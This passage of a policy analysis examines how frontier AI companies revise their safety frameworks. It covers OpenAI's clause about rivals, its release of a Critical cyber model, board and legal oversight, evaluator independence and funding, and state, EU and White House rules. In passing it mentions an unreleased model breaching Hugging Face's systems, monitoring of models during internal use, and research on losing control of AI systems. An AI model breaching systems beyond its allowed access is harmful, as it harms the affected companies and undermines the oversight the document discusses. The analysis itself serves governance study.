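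OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has its own procedure for changes. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The newer document lists who may propose changes, including the Safety Advisory Group, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. The legal department runs the process. OpenAI presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and publishes a changelog with its reasons within 30 days of the update.

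This procedure is better documented, and it lets safety staff start a change. But presenting a change to directors for oversight doesn't give them a vote on it, and a reader may not learn of a change that weakens the standards until a month after it takes effect.

### The clause about rivals

In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI added a clause on what it may do if another developer's model reaches High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models in that area. It must meet three conditions:

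- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reasoning resembles Anthropic's marginal risk argument. A careless rival raises the danger to everyone, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce that danger. OpenAI included the third condition to avoid a race to the bottom.

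Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might now release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. Experts were split, and several praised OpenAI for publishing an updated framework voluntarily. Fortune's summary leaves out the clause's substantial conditions, but the clause still weakens the framework because it permits something the old rule excluded. OpenAI listed the change in its change log under "Clarify our focus on marginal risk".

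The third condition offers limited protection, because if a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could satisfy it with only slightly stronger ones. If several companies adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer. The first condition would have to prevent this, and OpenAI alone judges whether it has met that condition. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI requires no additional approval when it relies heavily on this argument.

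OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already pose. None of the three conditions applies to this assessment, so the group could accept weaker safeguards partly because of a rival's model, and OpenAI would not have to acknowledge an adjustment under the clause.

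The clause was still in the framework when OpenAI released its first Critical model in September 2026. OpenAI did not mention the clause when it announced its plans for a revision.

In April 2025, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, arguing that it did not fit the new criteria and often needed a response from society as a whole. Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a wider response did not excuse the company from making its own. OpenAI has since included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, a document written for regulators, though it calls its approach there exploratory.

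A more mixed assessment, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version better organised and much better on the risk that a model misbehaves while staff use it inside the company. But it said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not say how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked. This omission also makes weakening harder to detect, since OpenAI can accept weaker evidence without changing the framework's text.

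### Releasing a Critical model before revising the rules

The 2025 framework contains detailed examples of safeguards for High models but not for Critical ones. OpenAI instead promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Another of its unreleased models had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said on August 18 that the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)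 reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the rules.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. The post still linked to the April 2025 announcement when it mentioned the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI released the model on September 3, and its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as the most capable the company had broadly deployed.

OpenAI did tighten its practices during those weeks. For two weeks it paused one kind of training on the models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. It isolated risky work from the internet and extended its monitoring, which took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes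 that it is a false alarm. Many Astra workloads stayed paused in August until they could meet the new security requirements.

Whether OpenAI kept to its framework depends on what "specified" means. When OpenAI promised to halt development, it did not say where it must specify the safeguards, so a blog post may be enough. It expected to update the framework but did not promise to. On this reading, OpenAI broke no rule. But it set the requirements for its most dangerous model so far without formally amending the framework, so anyone who later wants to know whether those requirements have weakened will have to compare blog posts.

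OpenAI says it intends to involve external organisations as its approach develops. That could improve the next version, but OpenAI is promising only to consult these organisations, not to require their approval for changes.

### The board committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described it as overseeing major model releases. Its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who would have been reviewing his own decisions. Altman left the committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. He served with Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

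The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a for-profit company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California examined the plan and agreed to terms with OpenAI before it went ahead.

Under the terms published by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, the committee belongs to the Foundation's board. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the model passes the company's own thresholds. On safety and security questions, the for-profit company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors have to balance their company's mission with stockholders' financial interests.

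Under these terms, if the chief executive raised a threshold too far, the committee could leave the new text in place and stop each model that relied on it. This would be harder than refusing to approve the text, because the committee would be stopping a finished product, perhaps days before its launch, instead of objecting to a paragraph months earlier.

The terms also limit overlap between the two boards. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board and may attend the for-profit company's board meetings as an observer, but he cannot be one of its directors. Within a year of the restructuring, the Foundation had to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who did not sit on the company's board. The other three committee members sat on both boards at the time of the restructuring, so they were helping to run the business whose releases they might have to stop. The rule about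 considering only the mission reduces that conflict, but it is hard to enforce because a director can nearly always give a safety reason for a decision made partly for commercial reasons.

### Staff who answer to the company

The committee and the advisory group both depend on employees to tell them what a model can do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

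The two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for the separate risks, but disagree about whether the Preparedness team still exists. Constantin was concerned that no single team now sees all the risks together. The Safety Advisory Group is still supposed to see them all, since it receives the reports on every model the framework covers, but its members have other jobs as company leaders.

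On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the reason given was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside group that evaluates OpenAI's models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

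The dismissals and the reasons OpenAI gave for them are established. It is disputed whether the researchers broke the policies and whether OpenAI would have treated the same conduct differently if it had been less inconvenient. The researchers said in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That is plausible, but it rests on their judgement of colleagues' reactions.

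METR's work shows how such a dispute could arise even if everyone acted in good faith. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risks. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published post. An evaluator needs sensitive information, so some OpenAI employees have to share it. If the limits on sharing are unclear, an employee may think a conversation is part of an evaluation while the company considers it a leak.

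When that happens, the company decides who is right, and it can dismiss the employee. This is a weakness in the reporting line whichever account of the October dismissals is true. OpenAI promises in its framework that any employee can raise concerns about violations, but a researcher who thinks the company has set the wrong limits needs someone outside the reporting line to settle the question. In November, OpenAI began a pilot in which METR and three other organisations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for discussions with employees, disputes and conflicts of interest.

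### What a score for a framework measures

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The four groups of criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which includes oversight and audit. Total scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices found in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52 per cent.

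The gap between 35 and 52 per cent is useful because it shows that even the best-scoring company could improve a good deal by copying its competitors. The scores are less useful for judging whether anyone can stop a bad change. OpenAI's framework says the board may reverse a decision, but the text doesn't show how often, if ever, the board does so. Grading the document would also miss the committee's power to halt releases, which comes from the agreements with the attorneys general and is stronger than any power the framework gives the committee. The October dismissals would not have changed the grade either.

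## Rules in California, New York, the EU and the White House accord

Anthropic's board and OpenAI's chief executive can each approve a weaker safety framework on their own authority. Four recent sets of rules affect how companies write, revise or follow their safety standards: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. None requires a company to get outside approval for a change. They differ in who learns of the change, how soon, and what a government can do afterwards.

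| | Which changes count | Who must approve | What the company must disclose | Independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A "material modification", with no definition | Nobody named | New text and a justification, in public, within 30 days | Not required |
| RAISE Act (New York) | As in California | Nobody named | As in California, from January 1, 2027 | Not required |
| EU code | Any update | Whoever the company's own procedures name | Full text and changelog, to the regulator, within five business days | Required for most model tests, not for framework changes |
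| White House accord | Not covered | Nobody named | No duty to disclose changes | Required for checking controls, with no definition of "independent" |

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Only "large" developers must have a safety framework. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes these as developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

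A large developer must publish its framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), notes that the law does not define "material modification". The company therefore decides first whether its own edit is material, and the state can dispute that decision only if somebody notices the edit. A company would find it hard to argue that moving a numerical threshold is immaterial, but easier to argue this about changing "will" to "aims to" in one sentence, although Zhu's definition would count that change too.

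The 30 days are a deadline for publication, so a company can adopt a weaker rule, release a model under it and publish its explanation four weeks later. It doesn't have to publish a redline or list every edit. An explanation as incomplete as Anthropic's for version 3.0 might still satisfy the duty to give "a justification".

California's law leaves approval of changes to the company. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), the framework must assign governance and decision-making responsibilities and set out the criteria and triggers for updates. The developer must also comply with whatever it writes, so if its framework requires a board vote for every amendment and the chief executive skips the vote, the company has broken the law. However, the company remains free to remove that requirement through an amendment. A promise that Anthropic makes only in its Responsible Scaling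 Policy, and not in its separate compliance framework, may have no legal force.

The attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size, but a public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might harm it more than the fine.

California's penalties make an unannounced waiver riskier for a company than a weakening change. A company that releases a model in breach of its framework risks a penalty, but it avoids that risk if it first rewrites the framework to allow the release and publishes the new text in time. The law is still better than none, because a rewrite leaves a public text that people can compare with the old one.

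SB 53 does not require an independent reviewer. A developer's framework must cover third-party evaluations, but the law does not define who is independent enough to carry them out. A stricter bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly third-party audits. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Goodwin (2025) lists whistleblower protection among SB 53's main provisions. This protection could matter more than the publication rule for detecting changes that weaken safety standards, because an employee who knows that a "clarification" lets a particular model pass may be the only person able to tell the state.

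### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which it did in 2026. The amended act closely follows California's law. Starting January 1, 2027, large developers must publish a framework, comply with it, review it every year, and publish any material modification within 30 days, with a justification.

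New York is stricter in some other respects. A developer has 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeated violation can carry a penalty of up to $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. This could help catch changes that weaken a framework, since staff whose job is to read frameworks are more likely than a prosecutor with many other duties to notice an edit. But the office cannot approve or refuse amendments.

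Amendments weakened the act itself. The version that the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state could have used that ban to challenge a release even if the company had carefully rewritten its framework to allow it. The amendments removed the ban before it applied. They passed even though both houses of the legislature and the governor had to agree to them, which is more separate approvals than any change to a company framework needs.

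Congress could replace both state laws with a federal one but has not done so. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* at the end of September 2026 that Congress was at an impasse and that states were still passing AI laws despite its earlier attempts to pre-empt them. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

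### The EU code: any update, and the company's own approvers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. The code of practice is a voluntary way to meet those duties until European technical standards are ready. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show compliance another way. The chairs who led the drafting said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, in a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

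Unlike California, the EU requires signatories to record every change to their frameworks, not only material ones. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the company changed the framework. Within five business days of the update being "confirmed", the company must give the unredacted text to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

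A confirmed update is one that has received the "required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". The company sets those procedures itself and has to describe them in its framework, so the AI Office can at least find out whose approval is required. But the code sets no minimum number of approvals, and a company whose chief executive approves changes alone would meet this requirement.

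Signatories have to publish summaries of their framework and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive material. The AI Office could therefore receive a detailed changelog while the public sees only a short summary.

The code limits what a changed framework can contain. The framework must remain "at least state-of-the-art", which the drafters defined as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice. A company that weakened a commitment its competitors kept could fall below that level. Neither state law has such a constraint. However, it is hard to apply, and it would weaken if several leading companies dropped the same commitment, because the forefront would then arguably have moved.

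Signatories must also assess their frameworks every 12 months after releasing a model, or earlier if they have reason to believe that the framework has become inadequate or that they are not following it. Such reasons can include a serious incident, a near miss or a model gaining new abilities. In the assessment, the company considers whether its measures suit its current models and those it expects over the next 12 months. It also lists each departure from the framework, explains why it happened and provides a plan to prevent future departures.

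That list would help anyone investigating a later amendment. If a company missed a security requirement in May and removed it in June, the two entries together would suggest that it had changed the rule to fit its conduct. However, the company conducts the assessment itself, and the code does not require it to involve an outsider.

### Dividing the work inside the company

The code asks signatories to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs. The Commission will presume that a company has done this properly if it follows a particular arrangement, with simpler versions for small companies:

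- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees risk management.
- The executives who run activities such as research and product development manage the risks those activities create.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and must not also be in charge of research, products or other business that creates the risk.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board or independent body whether the measures are adequate, with help from outside auditors "as appropriate".

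Under the code, the head of product in the invented company from earlier could not also be the executive who monitors risk. This is the most specific rule on reporting lines in any of the four instruments, but the head of product and the chief risk officer may still both report to the chief executive, who can promote or dismiss either of them. The code does not specify who can dismiss the head of internal audit. A company can also fill all four roles without giving any of the people in them a vote on changes to the framework.

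The company also decides how much funding these roles get. Its management bodies must monitor whether the people in them have enough staff, money, information and computing power. An audit team that needs six people to examine a proposed change may have to request them from executives who want the change.

The drafters recognised that staff can face pressure. Their examples of a healthy risk culture include giving risk staff "sufficient independence" and not retaliating against people who report risks to the authorities. Because these are only examples, a company could omit some and argue that it had met the requirement in other ways. The chairs also thought that European law left gaps in the protection of AI whistleblowers and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for them.

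### When the EU requires outside evaluators

Signatories must have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks as part of the full assessment before release. A signatory can skip this testing if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

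The second exception is understandable, since few organisations can test for risks such as help with biological weapons. But the company decides whether an applicant is "adequately qualified", and it may prefer to find that nobody is. The AI Office can partly check this decision, because the company must justify having no outside evaluator in its report on the model.

To qualify, evaluators must have expertise in the risk, skill in testing models and secure ways to handle information, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. They must also be independent, which the code defines as having "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company or its affiliates and being free from the company's control in reaching conclusions. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies must protect that freedom.

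The financial part of the code's definition is stricter than Anthropic's rule against choosing reviewers who rely "entirely" on AI companies, at least for ties to the company under test. Presumably an evaluator that earns 2 per cent of its income from the company would qualify and one that earns 60 per cent would not, but the code sets no threshold between them. The definition also covers only ties to that company and its affiliates. An evaluator could earn its whole income from five AI companies in equal parts, depend on none of them in particular, and still have good reason to avoid a reputation for harsh reports.

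The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. These provisions cover tests of models, and the code does not require an outside evaluator to examine changes to the framework.

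### What the Commission can do

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, 3 per cent is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

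The Commission cannot veto an amendment before a company adopts it. Its power is closer to that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop models that rely on a bad rule even if the rule stays in place. To use this power, the Commission needs staff who can read a changelog and understand what a new threshold would allow. When the Commission published the code in July 2025, the code's chairs called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also complained that nobody in the office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI.

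The chairs also wanted rules for changing the code. They proposed regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with input from independent experts, and emergency updates only in very rare cases. Regular dates would make it harder to time a revision around one company's release.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a two-page document with four layers of safeguards. Each company should have controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and an internal team that checks those controls. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls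 work. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone else and ensure that the company fixes problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements. Duball found that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3, and SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment to board review is weaker, as the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the companies "will aim"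 to have an independent board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The order of these dates causes a practical problem. An auditor normally compares what a company does with a fixed standard, but the companies can hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards have to exist. An auditor hired in December might advise on the standards it will later use in its audit. The companies could avoid this by keeping the auditor out of the drafting, but the published commitments don't require them to.

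The accord also doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that it doesn't establish who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm assessing controls it helped design. An assessment's scope could also be so narrow that customers mistake a favourable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system.

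Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and the remedies she proposes would bring it business. They include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, outside checks on audit quality and, where appropriate, accreditation (a formal check that an auditor is competent and impartial). Her criticism is still sound. The EU code has a definition of independence, though a disputable one. The accord has none, so a company that signed it can hire a firm that depends on that company for most of its income and still call the firm independent.

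The accord is equally vague about what makes the board committee independent. OpenAI could presumably point to its Safety and Security Committee, most of whose members sat on the company's board when it restructured. Anthropic could point to its safety and risk committee, whose two members owe their seats to the Trust. The two committees have quite different relationships with management and investors, but either might satisfy the accord.

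### Raising a security threshold under all four

Suppose the invented company has signed the EU code and the accord and is subject to both state laws. Its framework requires the strictest security for any model that can break into a small company's network without human help. Its next model can do that, and the extra security would take four months to build. The head of product proposes requiring the strictest security only for models that can break into a large, well-defended network, which the new model cannot do. The chief executive approves the change on Monday, March 1, 2027, as the framework allows. The company releases the model on March 15.

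The company does not have to tell any outsider about the change before March 1. It must send the AI Office the full text and the changelog by March 8, a week before the release. California and New York residents can read the new text and the justification by March 31, 16 days after the release.

California's attorney general could act if the company published late or released the model before approving the change. The same applies in New York. If the company has followed the steps in its own framework, neither state can penalise it simply for choosing a higher threshold, because neither state's law requires the threshold to be safe. Officials could still say publicly that they consider the new rule unwise.

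The EU is the only one of the four with grounds for objecting to the threshold itself. Its code requires companies to define a security goal that covers threats including insiders and criminal groups. The code describes such a criminal group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. If the second-strictest security can keep that group out, the company has a decent argument that it still meets this part of the code. Otherwise, raising the threshold has left the model without protection that the code expects. Companies may introduce security measures in stages as models become more capable, and a model less capable than one that anybody can already download is exempt from the security commitment.

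The company must also explain to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable, including a safety margin for errors in testing and for defences that fail. The explanation is due by the release date, although the Office may allow up to 15 more business days for the complete report if the company supplies an interim version with the main reasons. Moving the threshold makes the explanation harder to write, because the company has to defend releasing a model that, two weeks earlier, it would have considered too dangerous to hold under its present security.

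An outside evaluator would probably confirm that the model can break into small networks, but doesn't have to decide whether that ability warrants the strictest security. The code calls for independent reviews of the security itself only if the company's own expertise is inadequate.

If the Commission finds the explanation unconvincing, it can restrict the model's sale in Europe or fine the company. It could in theory act between March 8 and March 15, but a week is very little time to read the change, question the company and reach a decision that would survive a court challenge, so it is much more likely to act after the release. Even if the Commission took the model off the European market, the company could keep running it elsewhere, and the weights would remain under the weaker security.

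Under the accord, the external auditor would assess whether the company's controls are working. If the controls apply the new threshold correctly, the auditor could truthfully report that they work. A more demanding auditor might tell the board committee that the company had moved the threshold two weeks before a release that would have failed the old one. The committee is supposed to ensure the company fixes the problems auditors find, so it might tell the chief executive to restore the old threshold. The accord gives the committee no powers, so whether the chief executive would have to obey depends on the powers the company has given it.

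## Outside evaluators of AI companies: reporting lines, funding and conflicts

Who chooses an auditor, who pays it and what its contract lets it publish partly determine whether it will mention that a company moved a threshold just before a release. The evaluation group METR relies mainly on donations, other evaluators charge the companies they examine, and the US government runs a small testing centre. Each arrangement protects the reviewer from some kinds of pressure but not others.

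### Proposed rules for auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outsiders with access to confidential information verify leading AI developers' claims about safety and security. These auditors would compare a company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practices. If the company weakened its policies, an auditor who checked only for compliance with them would miss the change, but knowing what other developers do would help the auditor see that the company had lowered its standards.

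Under the proposal, auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People moving between AI companies and audit work, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. An auditor who hopes to work for a company later has a reason to be lenient with it now, and Anthropic's criteria for its own reviewers don't cover prospective employment. The proposal also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

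Because audits differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues grade them by how much confidence a reader can place in the result:

| Assurance level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, through its programming interface, and a little internal information | Yes |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Key systems in more depth, internal safety documents, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026 |
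| 3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any area of concern the auditor chooses | No |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Enough of the company's systems, hardware and governance to detect active deception | No |

They recommend the first level as a baseline for advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors at these two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. At the second level, an auditor also starts to see how a company changes its rules, because the auditor can read records of decisions and staff can explain how decisions happen in practice. At the first level, an auditor might test a model thoroughly without learning that the company had rewritten the rule the model passed.

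The proposal's many contributors include staff of three organizations that evaluate AI models (METR, Apollo Research and Transluce) and of the testing firm UL Solutions. They know the work well, but their employers would gain if companies had to submit to audits.

Some evaluators have started writing common rules for themselves. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced a network of independent evaluation organisations and a new standard for independent evaluations. METR's *Careers* page lists this standard, AEF-1, among those METR has contributed to. A standard that evaluators write for themselves raises the same problem as a company's safety framework, because the organisations that have to meet it can also loosen it.

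In 2025, Conrad Stosz and colleagues published one of the more precise rules on personal stakes. As *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in it. Enforcing the rule requires someone to check who owns shares, but Kalkar and colleagues found that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist yet.

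In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN argues that when a company pays for its own audit, outsiders will always suspect a loss of impartiality. He says an accreditor must therefore oversee the audit firms and check that they all follow the same rules. According to Fathom, clients currently choose evaluators by reputation and personal contacts.

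States have begun to fill the gap in different ways. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law of September 2026, SB 813, under which a state agency will designate verification organisations that can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, though developers do not have to use one. In Illinois, SB 315 will require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit of catastrophic risks from 2028. A company could comply with the Illinois law by using an auditor that California has never vetted.

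### Donations, fees and free tokens

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Foundations, pooled charitable funds, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute have supported it, and a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Without that rule, an engineer who became wealthy from Anthropic shares could become a major donor to the group that reviews Anthropic. The rule does not by itself exclude outside investors in AI companies, who would also profit from a favourable review.

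METR accepts significant quantities of free tokens from AI companies. Tokens are the fragments of text by which companies measure and charge for model use, so the gift has a cash value. It gives a company less leverage than a fee would, because METR could still pay its staff if the tokens stopped. However, the companies know that losing the tokens would make some of METR's research more expensive.

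Donations also pay for base salaries that METR describes as competitive with those at top AI labs. Competitive salaries reduce one conflict of interest, since evaluators have less to gain by pleasing a lab that might later hire them. They probably don't remove the conflict, because a lab can also offer shares.

The main objection to funding evaluators through donations is that there isn't enough money. An article in Tech Policy Press described philanthropic support for independent assessments as unpredictable and too small to sustain the field. Donors also influence which risks get attention. METR, for example, studies whether developers might lose control of their AI systems, which is presumably what many of its supporters want. A hospital worried about an unreliable diagnostic tool would need a different evaluator.

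Evaluators would have more money if they charged the companies they evaluate. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly and should follow the model of larger, established industries. Paid evaluators can hire people and plan ahead. If evaluators are expected to work for free, the field will also consist mostly of organisations that happen to have generous donors.

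Kalkar and colleagues object that a company which chooses and pays its evaluator can switch to another one. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of mortgages, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies therefore had a strong incentive to be generous, and they gave top ratings to packages full of risky loans.

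In that example, the bank's choice of agency did at least as much harm as its payment. If someone else had chosen the agency, the bank could have paid the same fee without being able to buy a better rating. British financial regulation partly separates choosing a reviewer from paying for one. The regulator can require a bank or other firm to be reviewed by an outside "skilled person", and sometimes appoints the reviewer itself, but the firm always pays. Economists have tested a similar separation with pollution auditors in India.

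AI evaluators who work for clients often help write the standard, which creates a further problem. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation startup Humane Intelligence and co-wrote the Kalkar paper, told Fathom that she works with the client "a hundred percent of the time" to define what "good" means. She has little alternative, since no agreed definition exists for, say, a driving assistant that doesn't distract the driver. But an evaluator and a client who agree on a test can also agree on an easier one next year, and no outsider has a copy of the old text.

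Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed similar limits on financial auditors. This ban would stop an evaluator from softening a report to protect a larger consulting contract, although it wouldn't settle who should write the test.

### A pooled fund

Under a pooled fund, AI companies would still pay for evaluations but would no longer choose the evaluator. The Tech Policy Press article proposed that companies contribute to a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would convene its founding members and provide the first money. Companies could set up the fund quickly because it needs no law, but they could also stop contributing after a few unwelcome reports. It would also be awkward for the Forum to defend an evaluator the donors disliked, since it convenes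 them.

Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a fund that companies would be legally required to pay into, with fees due in advance on a sliding scale. An administrator would collect the fees, and neither companies nor evaluators would have a say in its governance. Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan, and a committee whose members serve fixed terms would oversee the assignments. The committee would first judge whether each plan was technically adequate, then compare prices only among the adequate ones.

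If the committee assigned a laboratory known for harshness, the company could object only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification. The evaluator would be paid as it reached agreed milestones, regardless of how many failures it found. A reserve fund would pay for retests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

The precedents for using pooled money to hire private evaluators are imperfect. US companies pay compulsory fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, but they still hire and pay the auditors themselves. Drug companies' fees help pay for reviews by the Food and Drug Administration, which is a government regulator rather than a private evaluator.

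Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to run the board for six years, and a separate group of trustees must consent before a board member's contract ends early. Members are therefore fairly safe from dismissal if they displease Meta, but the board as a whole is less secure because it depends on Meta to refill the trust.

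A compulsory fund needs a legislature to create it, and most of the bodies in the design don't exist. The fund would also give its administrator a great deal of power, because an evaluator that offended the administrator could lose all its work, rather than the one client it would lose today. Kalkar and colleagues want a publicly accountable body to approve the fund's budget, which protects the fund from the companies but could expose it to pressure from politicians. They acknowledge that the separate body that licenses evaluators may need insulation from political shifts. Two of the four authors work at Humane Intelligence, which might benefit from such a fund, though their design would also stop the company from choosing its own clients.

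### METR inside Anthropic

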